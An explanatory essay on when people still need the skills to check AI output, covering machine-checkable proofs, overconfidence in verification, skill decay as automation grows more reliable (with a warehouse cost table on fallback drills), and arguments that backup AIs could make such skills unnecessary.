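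When a model declines to answer, its user knows to find the answer some other way. If it instead guesses half the time, the user has to find the 20 wrong answers among 80. A cautious model therefore reduces the need for skill at checking answers, but not at finding them. The rate covers only factual questions, so it doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes in a contract or a computer program.

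### Work that a machine can check

For some work, a computer can do nearly all the checking. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If an AI produced a ten-million-line proof in Lean, nobody would have to read through it, which would take almost 350 days at a line a second for eight hours a day.

People still have to make sure the computer checked the statement they wanted proved. This requires understanding the statement, but not being able to prove it.

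No program can check in this way whether a research proposal is good. A proposal without errors can still address a question that isn't worth answering, or describe an experiment that couldn't answer its question. An AI can give its opinion, but somebody has to compare that opinion with experts' judgement, or wait to see how the research turns out, to learn how far to trust it.

AI may be much better at judging a tax return or a translation. But where AI can't yet tell good work from bad, having a second AI check the first won't help much, so a person needs the expertise to check the work.

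People don't always know when their checking has failed. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) repeatedly surveyed students and staff at a German university over six months and gave them four maths problems. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, where participants' confidence in their answers was about 35 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the difficult part of solving problems with AI is now verifying the solution rather than producing it. This is weak evidence, because each round had only 21 to 36 participants, there was no comparison group, and people were overconfident about hard maths problems long before chatbots.

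### Which skill does checking require?

Whether checking takes all of the old skill depends on the kind of mistake. If the marking software flags a fold of healthy tissue, a doctor only has to recognise healthy tissue. If it misses an adenoma, the doctor can find out only by searching the bowel, which is the task the software was supposed to do. People can often spot something wrong in finished work they couldn't have produced themselves, but to notice that something is missing they may have to redo much of the task.

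A clear specification can replace some of the need for programming skill. If a manager specifies that a program must produce the same payroll as last month for staff whose details haven't changed, a computer can test that without the manager knowing how to program. But the manager has to know payroll well enough to think of the test. A program that handles the usual cases but gets maternity pay wrong will pass if nobody thought to test for it.

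Whether a skill is still needed also depends on how soon a bad result becomes visible. A diner who can't cook can still recognise bad soup, and the mistake wastes one bowl. The fault in a bad radiation plan may not be apparent until after the treatment, so a clinician has to recognise it beforehand.

People could therefore give up some of the skills used to do a task and keep the ability to describe and judge the result. But they may learn to judge the result by doing the task. In Shen and Tamkin's study, for example, programmers who had worked with AI lagged furthest behind at finding errors. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI, and that other institutions have people commit to a judgement before they consult it. Framing a problem exercises the ability to say what is wanted. Committing to a judgement first exercises more of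 the original skill and gives people something to compare with the AI's answer.

### Rarer failures and less practice

When an AI is more reliable, people get less practice doing the task themselves, so each failure may do more damage. Suppose a warehouse's ordering system fails four times a year. The staff take over often enough to stay good at ordering stock, and each failure costs 10,000 dollars. A better system fails twice a year, but the staff are out of practice and each failure costs 25,000 dollars. The yearly loss rises from 40,000 to 50,000 dollars, even though the system fails half as often.

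This can't go on forever, because people can't lose more skill than they have. Suppose a failure costs 30,000 dollars if nobody can do the work at all. The last column of the table shows how much the warehouse would save if drills kept the loss per failure at 10,000 dollars, before subtracting the cost of the drills.

| Failures per year | Loss per failure without drills | Yearly loss without drills | Yearly saving from drills |
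|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

If the drills cost 8,000 dollars a year, they are worthwhile when there are one or two failures a year. They are not worthwhile when there are four, because the failures themselves provide the practice, or when there is only one in ten years. Bainbridge's advice to train people most for the most reliable machines therefore holds only up to a point, which depends on the stakes. If each failure cost 1 million dollars without practice and 10,000 with it, the same drills would be worthwhile even for a failure that came once a century.

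The example assumes that the firm uses the better system for the same work. But people trust a more reliable machine with more important work and may remove other safeguards, so the loss from a failure can keep growing after people have lost the skill.

It is also hard to keep people checking for errors when almost every answer is right. Singh and colleagues cite a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) in which, as AI improves, motivating people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI.

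### Could AI make most fallback skills unnecessary?

Someone who expects AI to keep improving can argue that most of these needs are temporary. If one AI is unavailable, another can take over, and the models people can download are only months behind the best ones. Computers can already check proofs that are too long for anyone to read, and people could rewrite more kinds of work so that a computer can check it. AI can also help people relearn a forgotten skill quickly when they need it.

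Human checking may not be worth much. Singh and colleagues cite a review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two did alone, especially when that was the AI. They also cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which a language model diagnosed cases well by itself but didn't improve the diagnoses of physicians who could consult it. If a person's corrections do more harm than good, paying to maintain their skill so they can check the AI is a waste of money.

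This argument probably holds for a large share of routine work, including most of what office workers now do by hand when a chatbot is down. It is much weaker for emergencies that leave no time to switch systems, and for open-ended work such as choosing between research proposals, where no computer can check the result.

A backup AI also protects only against failures that it doesn't share with the main one. Two models in the same data centre may go down together, and two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement proves little. The experiments on human checking mostly measure average performance, but a fallback has to work in the rare case where the AI is unavailable or badly wrong. During a power cut, for example, a doctor may be the only person who can treat the patient, even if she adds nothing to the AI's work on an ordinary day.

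A firm that keeps its experts in practice five years longer than necessary wastes five years of training costs. If it stops too early, it may need many years to train new experts, and the people who could have taught the skills that nobody wrote down may have retired.
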